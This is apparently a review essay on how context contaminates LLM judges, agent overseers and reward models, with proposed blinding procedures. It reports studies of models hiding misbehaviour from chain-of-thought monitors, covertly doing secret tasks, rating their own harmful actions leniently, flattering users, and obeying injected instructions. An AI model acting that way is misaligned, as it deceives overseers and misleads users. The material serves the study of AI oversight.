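Three people also classified 97 of the flips without seeing the models' labels. By majority vote, they labelled 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The models agreed with them on 74% of the flips but used the hallucination label far too often, for 26 flips compared with the annotators' nine. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the annotators labelled 59 flips (61%) over-trust, but over-trust is the most common type on either count.

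Over-trust may be the main source of error in the two Claude judges because they are good investigators. A judge that nearly always finds the decisive evidence will make most of its remaining mistakes in weighing it. Brown and colleagues compare this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with people, which some earlier studies found to increase with model size. But they tested only four judges, so they cannot separate the effect of capability from that of Anthropic's training.

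Some deference is also reasonable, because the judge cannot know that the expert is wrong and a real expert would usually be right. Deference is much harder to defend when the judge has just counted the rows itself.

The Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they took more turns to investigate (correlations of 0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6), while GPT-OSS and Qwen3 flipped less often in longer runs (−0.27 and −0.12). Brown and colleagues infer that telling the Claude judges to look harder would not solve the problem, but the correlations don't establish this, because the researchers did not control how long the judges investigated. Judges may take longer on difficult items and also flip more easily on them, or a judge may keep looking because the evidence contradicts the note.

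### Which notes have the most effect

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 records of failed tasks and a list of seven or nine possible types of error. The judge marked the types it found, first without a note and then with one. The score was the percentage of initially unmarked types that the judge marked after reading the note.

Asserting that the errors were present had a much larger effect than asking the judge to check for them. Assertions scored 65% or 46%, depending on their grammatical form, while requests to check scored 22% to 24%. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length.

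The same kind of assertion scored 80% when it was attributed to a domain expert, 69% for a reviewer, 62% with no source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier LLM judge. An earlier LLM verdict is probably the most common kind of note in an automated pipeline, and it had the smallest effect of the five, though still a substantial one. Scores also fell with the note's confidence, from 62% when it stated the errors as certain to 22% when it described them as only possible.

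These scores measure how much the judge was influenced, but not whether its marking became less accurate. The researchers had no verified list of the errors in each task, so some of the extra errors the judge marked may have been real. They also tested only one judge.

For the pass-or-fail verdicts, they compared notes in the two directions. The table gives the harmful flip rate for each.

| Dataset | Good work failed after a negative note | Bad work passed after a positive note |
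|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software repair | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, the judges were easier to push towards failing good work than towards passing bad work. This is possibly because a single defect can justify a fail, while a pass requires everything to be right, so a judge can more easily find grounds to agree with a negative note. Brown and colleagues suggest that software repair was the exception because the agent's record often contains passing tests, which make a fail harder to justify. They also suspect that some judges had seen this widely used benchmark in training.

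The direction of an overseer's error matters because wrongly rejecting good work wastes time, while wrongly approving a harmful action may allow damage.

### Calibrating the judge or blinding it

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6:

- A one-line warning told the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion.
- A checklist required it to cite specific evidence for each requirement.
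- A page of grading advice drew on its past mistakes.
- An audit without tools overturned any "fail" verdict that did not cite a specific failure.

The table also includes helpful flips, where the note corrected a wrong blind verdict.

| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Grading advice | 8% | 13% |
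| Audit of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The warning reduced harmful flips the most, but it also removed more than half of the helpful ones. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote both the warning and the grading advice knowing what kind of note the judge would receive. In text-only judging, a similar warning had mixed results.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should calibrate judges rather than blind them. A calibrated judge would follow an earlier verdict only when its own investigation confirmed it. They point out that notes sometimes lead to better work. In about a third of the helpful flips, the judge made a decisive new check. In one case, a web page was blocked, and the blind judge assumed the agent's claim about a list of films was correct. With the note, the judge found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false.

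The benefits are less clear than this example suggests. The judge had already failed the same answer in one of its three blind runs. Of the helpful flips, 38% came from reinterpreting evidence that the judge already had, and 29% from deferring to a note that happened to be right.

The experiment also makes notes look less accurate than they usually are. Every note contradicted the judge's blind verdict, so a note was right only when the judge was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time. Most real reviewers would be right more often than that.

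Suppose instead that an earlier reviewer is right 90% of the time and a blind judge 75% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the reviewer's note affects the judge only when they disagree. At the rates in the first row of the table, among 1,000 items:

- The reviewer is wrong and the judge right on 75 items, and the note spoils about 14 of those verdicts.
- The reviewer is right and the judge wrong on 225 items, and the note corrects about 68 of those verdicts.

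Seeing the notes would raise the judge's accuracy from 75% to about 80%, but only to about 77% with the warning. Brown and colleagues are therefore right that a blanket warning can lead a judge to discard useful information.

But the reviewer alone would be right 90% of the time, so the judge would have gained accuracy only by partly copying a better source. If the judge stays blind, the two agree on 700 items, and about 96% of those verdicts are correct. They disagree on the other 300, which the pipeline can send for a further check.

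If a pipeline can combine verdicts in this way, blinding is the better choice. Calibration makes more sense when the judge's verdict is final and nobody will compare it with the earlier review, but none of the four remedies achieved calibration. A context manager might also get the benefit of a second look by asking the judge to recheck a particular claim without revealing the earlier verdict, though Brown and colleagues did not test this.

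### What overseers lose when they see less

Withholding an earlier verdict from a grader is different from withholding the background to the work. In software, showing a reviewer only the altered lines takes the least work, but a change can look correct on its own and still break another part of the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this method. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code.

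How much background a reviewer has also depends on when it does the review. During training, automated checks can use extra information, such as exactly what the developer wanted. A reviewer of real code often has to work from incomplete specifications, and it raises false alarms when it misjudges the developer's intentions. OpenAI therefore trains its code reviewer separately from the checks it uses in training.

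Anthropic compared different amounts of context for an overseer in Claude Code, its coding agent. The overseer allows or blocks potentially damaging actions, such as deleting shared files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the overseer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's messages or tool outputs.

The developers removed the agent's messages so that the agent could not talk the overseer into a bad decision, and removed the tool output because it may contain hostile instructions. Putting both back made the overseer worse at judging cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The overseer missed the fewest dangers when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

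This fits the forensic definition of task relevance. An overseer needs the user's request to decide whether the user authorised an action, but it can usually decide without the agent's argument that the action is fine. But the evidence is thin, because the test set contained only 52 real cases and Anthropic gives no scores for the rejected versions.

The chosen version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 dangerous ones. In most of the misses the developers examined, the overseer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up code, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

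The shielding also has a drawback. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the overseer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

Even with this limited view, the overseer can catch more dangerous commands than people do. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it caught 89% of them, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

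OpenAI's counterpart, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026), is a separate agent that also weighs the user's intent, along with the computing environment, the security policy and the likely effects of an action. It can approve a risky action if the user has explicitly asked for it. It blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent had gone too far, and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The team found that more powerful models were better at recognising both danger and what users wanted, but did not report how the overseer performed without this context.

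The monitored model's reasoning is harder to classify. For some questions it is the best evidence available. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper, finds that longer reasoning usually makes misbehaviour easier to detect, though detection is still imperfect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that a monitor missed covert misbehaviour more often without access to the reasoning.

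*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints and checked whether their reasoning and final answers acknowledged the influence. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged it, the final answer did not, so an overseer who saw only the answer would have missed the acknowledgment. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither acknowledged it, so reading the reasoning helps but does not reveal every case.

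These findings are consistent with Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's messages from its overseer, because the two kinds of monitor check for different things. An overseer deciding whether a user authorised a deletion mainly needs the request and the command, while one deciding whether an agent is deliberately working against its user may need to know why the agent acted. Anthropic treats the two methods as complementary, since a harmless-looking action can have a harmful purpose and a model can leave its real purpose out of its reasoning. With a separate overseer for each decision, the agent's justifications cannot influence the decision about its commands.

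### Leniency towards an overseer's own work

Developers often ask an agent to check its own work in the same conversation where it did the work. This is simple and lets the model reuse computation it has already done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this setup makes the check less reliable in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

Ten models rated code and other actions in three ways. In the first, the user presented the work in a new conversation. In the second, the work appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the work and rated it in the same response. The researchers also varied whether the work really came from the model that rated it.

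For code, they could compare the ratings with test results. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT-5's ratings of its own code scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.89 in the same response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for incorrect code.

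Another test used insecure code that models had written because of instructions hidden in the code files. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve such code when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

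Simply telling a model that it had written the code changed its score only slightly, usually by less than half a point out of 10. Removing the author's name from a prompt would therefore not solve this problem, because the work's position in the conversation also implies who wrote it. Grading the work in a new conversation avoids the problem.

A paired test has to include the agent's own work, or it can miss the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same formats, its ratings scored 0.99 even when the code was presented as Sonnet's own. A developer who tests a self-checking agent only on code from other models could therefore conclude that the format is safe. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so they could not determine how strong the bias is in long sessions.

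Labels can still affect some models' grades. Anthropic had Claude models grade records of unacceptable behaviour that were attributed to either Claude or another company's model. Claude Opus 4.7 graded more leniently when told that the author was Claude, while Mythos 5 showed no significant difference.

OpenAI's code reviewer may have a related weakness, since it uses the same model as the agent that writes much of the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that it caught a larger share of known problems in human-written code than in the agent's code. Code authors made changes after 53% of its comments on human-written code and 46% of its comments on the agent's code. The reviewer may be too lenient towards the agent's code or share the agent's blind spots, but the problems in that code may also be harder to find. Reviewing the same code with an equally capable model from another developer would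 help separate these explanations.

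## Reward models and the context they score

When context contaminates a reward model, it can change what another model learns to write as well as the score of a single response.

Most reward models are language models that developers have modified to output a single number instead of text. Developers train the reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared, so it learns to score the preferred one higher. The model they want to improve then writes several responses to each prompt and learns from the reward model's scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

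A reward model usually receives the whole conversation as well as the response, so its input includes any opinions or personal details the user has mentioned. Some systems also give it a rubric, and a few have given it the reasoning that the graded model wrote before answering.

### Which shifts affect training

The standard formula for learning from comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2:

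P = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r1 and r2 are the two scores. P depends only on their difference, so a context that raises or lowers both by the same amount doesn't change P.

Such a shift also cancels in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that compares each response with the others written for the same prompt:

normalised score = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

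Suppose four responses to a prompt score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows the scores if context lowers all four by 0.2, or if it raises only the third by 0.3 because that response agrees with the user's stated opinion. Normalised scores are in brackets.

| Response | Original | All lowered by 0.2 | Third raised by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 (1.34) | 0.6 (1.34) | 0.8 (0.99) |
| Second | 0.6 (0.45) | 0.4 (0.45) | 0.6 (0.11) |
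| Third | 0.4 (−0.45) | 0.2 (−0.45) | 0.7 (0.55) |
| Fourth | 0.2 (−1.34) | 0.0 (−1.34) | 0.2 (−1.65) |
| Passes at 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Lowering every score leaves the order and the normalised scores unchanged, so GRPO would train the model in the same way. But the lower scores matter if the developer uses a fixed pass mark, such as to decide which responses to keep for training. At a pass mark of 0.5, the number of passes falls from two to one.

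The bonus for agreement moves the third response into second place and changes its normalised score from negative to positive, so training encourages a kind of response that it would otherwise have discouraged.

Normalisation can also magnify a small bias, so contamination can have a large effect when the responses are otherwise about equally good. If all four responses had the same score, their normalised scores would be zero and would give GRPO no training signal. A bonus of 0.02 for one of them would give it a normalised score of 1.73, higher than any in the table.

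In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of shift in a reward model from the openly available Skywork family. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, where this should not affect the answer, and scored the same response under both.

On average, a response scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a black person, or a man rather than a woman. GRPO cancels this preference, although a fixed pass mark would not. Responses also received a bonus of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when they were scored under the prompt the model had written them for. GRPO does not cancel this bonus, which rewards a model for responding differently to prompts about the two groups.

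When Demir and colleagues trained a small model with these scores, it became more helpful, but its answers to the two groups also diverged. They tried four remedies. The one that worked best on open-ended answers swapped words such as "he" and "she" so that both groups' responses could be scored under the same prompt. All four slowed the growth of the bias without preventing it.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

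Sycophancy in reward models comes at least partly from the human comparisons used to train them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

More recent reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*, using questions with known answers. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view. They then added the user's suggested answer, sometimes wrong and sometimes correct, to the prompt. The table shows how often each reward model favored the user's suggested answer.

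| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The first column is in effect a harmful flip rate, since every blind verdict was correct. The second column helps separate sycophancy from general sensitivity to added text. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, switched from the correct answer in about 40% of cases even when the user supported that answer, so general sensitivity may explain much of its 63.3%. AllenAI's model almost never did so, so sycophancy probably explains its 58.3%. All five are small open models, and the results may not apply to leading AI companies' private reward models.

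Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases by deleting the corresponding signal from a reward model's activations. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answer options. The method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

Shapira and colleagues examined how training amplifies the bias. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of training. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with a user's false belief and half correct it, and all get the same score except for a 0.3 bonus for agreement. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which raises the share of responses that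 agree from 50% to about 82%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several ordinary responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on these prompts and fell on the others.

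A higher average score for responses that endorse the user's opinion does not prove that the opinion caused it, because a reward model that cannot identify the correct answer might score the wrong one higher anyway. Fein and colleagues excluded questions that the reward model got wrong when the user's opinion was withheld, so their results are better evidence of context contamination.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias may be stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also compares the responses, since that person may share the prompt's mistake. They did not test this, but if they are right, having someone else compare the responses would reduce the bias.

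### Different inputs for different scores

Withholding the user's opinion from a reward model altogether would make some responses harder to judge. A reply to someone who is anxious and mistaken should correct the mistake tactfully, and a grader can't judge its tact without knowing what the person believes. But the opinion is task-irrelevant when the grader is judging the reply's factual accuracy.

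A developer could therefore score accuracy and tone separately. The accuracy grader would be given the question and the response but not the user's opinion, while the tone grader would be given the whole conversation. If tone can add at most 0.1 to the total, a bonus for agreement could raise the third response in the earlier example from 0.4 to no more than 0.5, and it would still rank third.

The accuracy grader still needs any facts the user supplied. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence from pressure. A user who explains how the body processes a drug is giving evidence, whereas one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure, which is irrelevant to accuracy.

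Their own method comes close to using separate inputs. For each question, a model wrote a baseline answer from the available evidence, without pressure from the user. They then trained models to answer the same question under pressure, using a reward with five parts. For mathematics and physics, one part measured factual correctness, using a small language model to estimate whether the baseline answer implied the new answer. The small model's input did not include the user's pressure. Another part compared the new answer with the user's opinion to penalise agreement.

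The training reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 17 percentage points on an outside test in which users suggested wrong answers. But if the baseline answer is wrong, the reward favours repeating the error. The reward also penalises agreement when the evidence supports the user, although its other parts may outweigh that penalty.

Separating inputs does not help if the rubric rewards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes grading rubrics that emphasise values such as user autonomy. None mentions sycophancy, but one includes an instruction for the judge to penalise responses that "challenge the user's position".

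A rubric can also help expose the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built a reward model that gives a separate weight to each behaviour in a rubric. The weights came from preferences that another model had expressed while following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sycophancy received a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. The trained model's ratings of a text then depended less, but still somewhat, on whether the user claimed to like it.

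### Adapting bias tests for judges

Many bias tests for LLM judges do not work on a reward model that scores one response at a time. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used nine kinds of test from the CALM benchmark, in which a judge chooses between two responses. They note that five of the nine do not apply to such reward models because those tests reorder the responses or refer to them by label. One swaps the two responses, and the others attach the names of well-known AI models to them, claim that most people prefer one, add an irrelevant detail about one, or attribute an identity to one.

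The other four do apply, but they all change the response rather than its context. They pad the response, break its reasoning, add a fake citation or make its tone more emotional.

A developer can measure context contamination by scoring the same two responses with and without the context in the conversation, then comparing the margins between their scores. If the context shifts both scores equally, the margin does not change. *DynaCF* (2026) uses the same kind of margin to test for sensitivity to style, but it rewrites the better response.

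Some existing tests can also be adapted. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) adds a statement like "I am a woman" to the start of a response to see whether the score changes. This resembles CALM's identity test. Fein and colleagues tested for order effects by rearranging the answer options within a single prompt, and found significant effects in all five reward models they tested.

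A change in score can influence training even when it is too small to change which option a model prefers, so counting changed preferences is not enough. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that output a probability for each option without writing any text. For four kinds of cue, including fake citations and claims about what most people prefer, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts without changing its verdict. The verdict changed on about as many prompts. A developer who used these probabilities as rewards would train on both kinds of change.

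After correcting one bias, developers should test for the others again. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that training may then exploit a different bias. Corrections can also go too far. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, penalise length so much that they sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

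### Keeping reasoning hidden from the reward

Some developers also try to hide a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, from the grader that sets its reward. Forensic blinding protects the examiner's verdict from outside influence, whereas this practice is meant to keep the verdict from influencing the reasoning. A fingerprint stays the same however examiners judge it, but a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to write reasoning that scores well. For example, it might stop mentioning a plan to cheat while continuing to cheat.

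Developers may therefore have to withhold reasoning from the reward model even when it would make the scores more accurate. Monitors can still read the reasoning, as long as developers don't use the monitors' judgments as rewards.

This separation can fail by accident. Anthropic (2025) stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's reasoning. But Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards, and in some cases to reward models. The error affected office tasks, tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

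Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason covertly or keep secrets. In one test of whether models could secretly carry out a second task, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may have contributed to this increase, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the earlier models.

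Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of all examples are affected, the chance of missing the problem is about 1 in 4,000, but if 0.01% are affected, the chance of finding it is only about 1%. A second suggestion is a paired test of the shielding, which is easier to apply on a large scale. The test automatically changes the reasoning, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual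 random variation.

Hiding the reasoning does not remove all pressure on it. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned partly from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and that the first models in this chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A flawed reward can also make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour, as *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found by comparing models that had learned to exploit such a reward with control models.

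## Withholding information from the grader

Once a developer has decided what a grader needs to know, they need a way to withhold everything else. In a forensic laboratory, a context manager does this.

### The forensic context manager

A working group on handwriting examination at the US standards agency NIST gives an example of what a context manager does. Police want to know whether a dead man or his twin brother wrote the man's suicide note. According to the police report, the brother has two convictions for violence and serious debts that the full inheritance would clear, and his DNA and fingerprint are on the note. All of this matters to the investigation, but the handwriting examiner should receive only the note, handwriting samples from both brothers, the fact that the samples date from about the same time as the note, and the question of whether the dead man, his brother or somebody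 else wrote it.

A context manager can work from a list of what to remove or a list of what to pass on. The NIST group cites research on firearms examination that favours listing what to pass on. Nobody can list every irrelevant fact in advance, and different people apply such a list differently. A list of permitted facts gives more consistent results and takes less time.

*Proposal for a methodology to manage contextual information in forensic handwriting examination*, by Paulo Akira Kunii of the Brazilian Federal Police, sets out a more detailed procedure. The context manager scans the documents, crops or hides irrelevant writing, and sends the images to the examiner with a short form. The form gives the dates of the writing and any known illness or injury that could have affected it. The examiner can ask for better images or more information, and the manager then contacts the investigator.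 After drafting a report, the examiner receives the whole file and assesses whether the shielding worked. The final report must explain any change of opinion at this point.

Kunii wants the context manager to be a trained handwriting examiner, because the images have to preserve details such as pen pressure. The NIST group is more flexible, suggesting that small laboratories could train administrative staff for the role and that examiners who work alone could manage context for one another. If irrelevant information reaches an examiner, the laboratory should record this and may reassign the case.

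Software can withhold some of the context. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a Dutch police process in which one examiner knows the case's context and decides how thoroughly to search for a match. After that, the computer system displays little more than the case number, an identifier for the fingerprint and the unit that entered it. Examiners also don't handle cases from their own region, presumably because they might have heard about them elsewhere.

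Laboratories that have tried such procedures report that they take only modest extra time and money. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* draws on interviews with 56 laboratory directors and section heads from 11 agencies. Some laboratories were successfully using procedures that others had dismissed as impractical. In some disciplines, laboratories completed more work because examiners spent less time on irrelevant details. *Contextual information management* describes a ten-case trial in New Zealand in which a second examiner checked bloodstain evidence blind. Staff widely agreed that the blind check hardly affected staffing, cost or time. Both findings rest mainly on reports from laboratory staff.

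Most laboratories still don't use a context manager. *DNAmix 2021* (Brinkac, Richetelli and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 83 DNA laboratories, mostly American, in 2021 and 2022. Sixty-eight gave their analysts all the case information at the start, nine had a person filter it, and three used a digital system.

There is also little direct evidence that context managers prevent errors. The NIST group called for research on whether redaction makes handwriting examiners more objective, and on when losing the information does more harm than the bias. But it told laboratories not to wait for the results, because it considered the existing evidence of bias sufficient.

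### A context manager for AI graders

A program can do most of this work for an AI grader. It holds the full record of each item and prepares the grader's input in five steps:

1. Copy only the permitted fields into a new prompt.
2. Remove names, earlier scores and reviewers' remarks from any free text in those fields.
3. Give competing answers neutral labels and shuffle their order.
4. Open a new session, so that the grader sees no earlier conversation.
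5. Log the exact input, the grader's version and settings, and the verdict. Store the key that links labels to authors where the grader cannot reach it.

*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which models rank one another's answers. The system labels the answers "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and so on, shuffles them separately for each judge, and withholds the key to the labels from the judges.

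Suppose the tenants' advice service wants an LLM judge to compare answers from two models, Atlas and Birch. The table shows one record before and after the program processes it.

| Field | Full record | Judge's input |
|---|---|---|
| Item number | atlas-relaunch-0417 | 7F3A |
| Question | "How much notice must my landlord give me?" | Unchanged |
| User's situation | Maria Lopez, has rented in Leeds for 14 months | Has rented in Leeds for 14 months |
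| Atlas's answer | "As Atlas, I would start with your contract..." | Answer B: "I would start with your contract..." |
| Birch's answer | "Your landlord must write to you..." | Answer A: "Your landlord must write to you..." |
| Rubric | Correct and complete legal content | Unchanged |
| Reference answer | A housing lawyer's answer | Held back until the judge has recorded a first reading |
| Earlier score | Atlas: 2 out of 5 | Omitted |
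| Reviewer's note | "Atlas looks wrong, and the law changed in spring" | Omitted |
| Stakes | A low score will delay Atlas's launch | Omitted |

Listing the fields the judge may see is safer than listing the fields to remove. A developer listing what to remove could easily overlook the item number, which includes the name of one of the models and hints at the launch. But a list of permitted fields is not enough, because Atlas states its own name in its answer, which the judge needs to see.

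A simple search can find known names in free text, but it can miss other revealing remarks. A second language model could screen the text if it does not also do the grading. Its edits need checking, because it has been exposed to the context and may remove too much or too little. A person still has to confirm the change in the law and update the reference answer.

The judge should be able to report that it lacks something it needs, as Kunii's examiner can. The program can then supply the item if it is on the permitted list, or refer the request to a person.

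When an overseer has tools, the program has to prepare a clean copy of the project's files as well as a clean prompt. Otherwise, an overseer that can open the project's change history can find out who wrote the code, and it may find an earlier review saved in the same folder.

The developer can check that the shielding works by regularly searching the logged inputs for forbidden material. This can reveal errors early, such as the one that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the code that calculated its rewards.

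### Replacing names the model already knows

Context can also come from outside the file. Kunii notes that a context manager cannot help if the examiner has already seen the documents in the news. Language models have a similar problem on a much larger scale, because a name in the prompt can lead a model to draw on what it learned about that name in training.

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) tested a way to measure this influence while building a system to find targets for cancer drugs. The method replaces each name with its own code, such as "Gene_088", wherever it appears. The analyst then looks for other features that could reveal the identity, shuffles the rows, and gives the coded and named versions to the same model in separate new sessions. The analyst then translates the codes back and compares the two results.

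For each of four cancers, a scoring formula that used no gene names selected 100 candidate genes. Claude then ranked the best 20, with instructions to use only numerical features, such as how often each gene is mutated.

| Cancer | Genes in both top-20 lists | Approved drug targets found with codes | Found with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 18 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 16 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
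| Colorectal cancer | 18 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Glioblastoma | 15 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Replacing gene names with codes changed 16% of the top 20 on average. Famous genes tended to rank higher when Claude saw their names. KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, ranked first for colorectal cancer by name but fifth by code. Claude justified ranking it first partly by citing existing drugs against KRAS, which the data did not mention. In glioblastoma, the lesser-known gene DPP8 ranked third by code but ninth by name, although it had the strongest signal of its kind in the data.

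Claude found all 11 known targets both with the names and with the codes. This is weak evidence that the codes do no harm, because there were so few targets, and two of the cancers had only one each. The codes also could not have improved the result, because Claude missed no targets when it saw the names.

Some of the 16% may be noise, because Cuccarese ran each version only once per cancer and did not compare two coded runs. In a second experiment, Claude picked the 20 best-value stocks from about 500 companies across five random shuffles. Revealing the companies' ticker symbols changed an average of seven of the 20 picks. Some companies moved in the same direction in most runs, which suggests that the changes were not all noise, but this experiment also did not compare two blind runs.

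The codes may not have hidden KRAS completely. Cuccarese warns that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies it. In one comparison of Claude's reasons, Claude mentioned mutations at "codon 12" and in a "GTPase domain" when the gene was coded. These are textbook facts about KRAS, but they are not among the seven features Cuccarese lists. Either the prompt contained more information than the list suggests or Claude recognised the gene.

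Cuccarese compares the rankings to show how much of a ranking comes from the supplied data and how much from the model's memory, and does not claim that the coded rankings are better. Drugs against KRAS do exist, and someone choosing a target would want to know that. Whether a grader should see the names depends on the question it has to answer. A judge ranking genes by the supplied features should not see them, but one recommending a research programme probably should.

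### Asking a model to ignore what it has seen

Telling a grader to ignore a fact is easier than removing the fact. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared the two approaches using GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers adapted 65 scenarios from an earlier dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. Each called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a blind version that mentioned neither. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the same model's answer to the blind version, using the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34, for example, means the odds differ by a factor of about 3.8.

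| Instruction | Qwen's average distance from its blind answer | GPT-4.1's average distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only the redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three reduced the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people. With the last instruction, the answers no longer differed significantly by race or gender, but individual answers were still far from the blind ones, which a developer who checked only the group averages would miss.

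Part of the added distance may come from the extra wording rather than from a failure to ignore race and gender. A neutral instruction of similar length would help separate these two causes. The distances also don't measure how many decisions changed, because when a model strongly favours one option, the odds can shift a lot without changing the answer.

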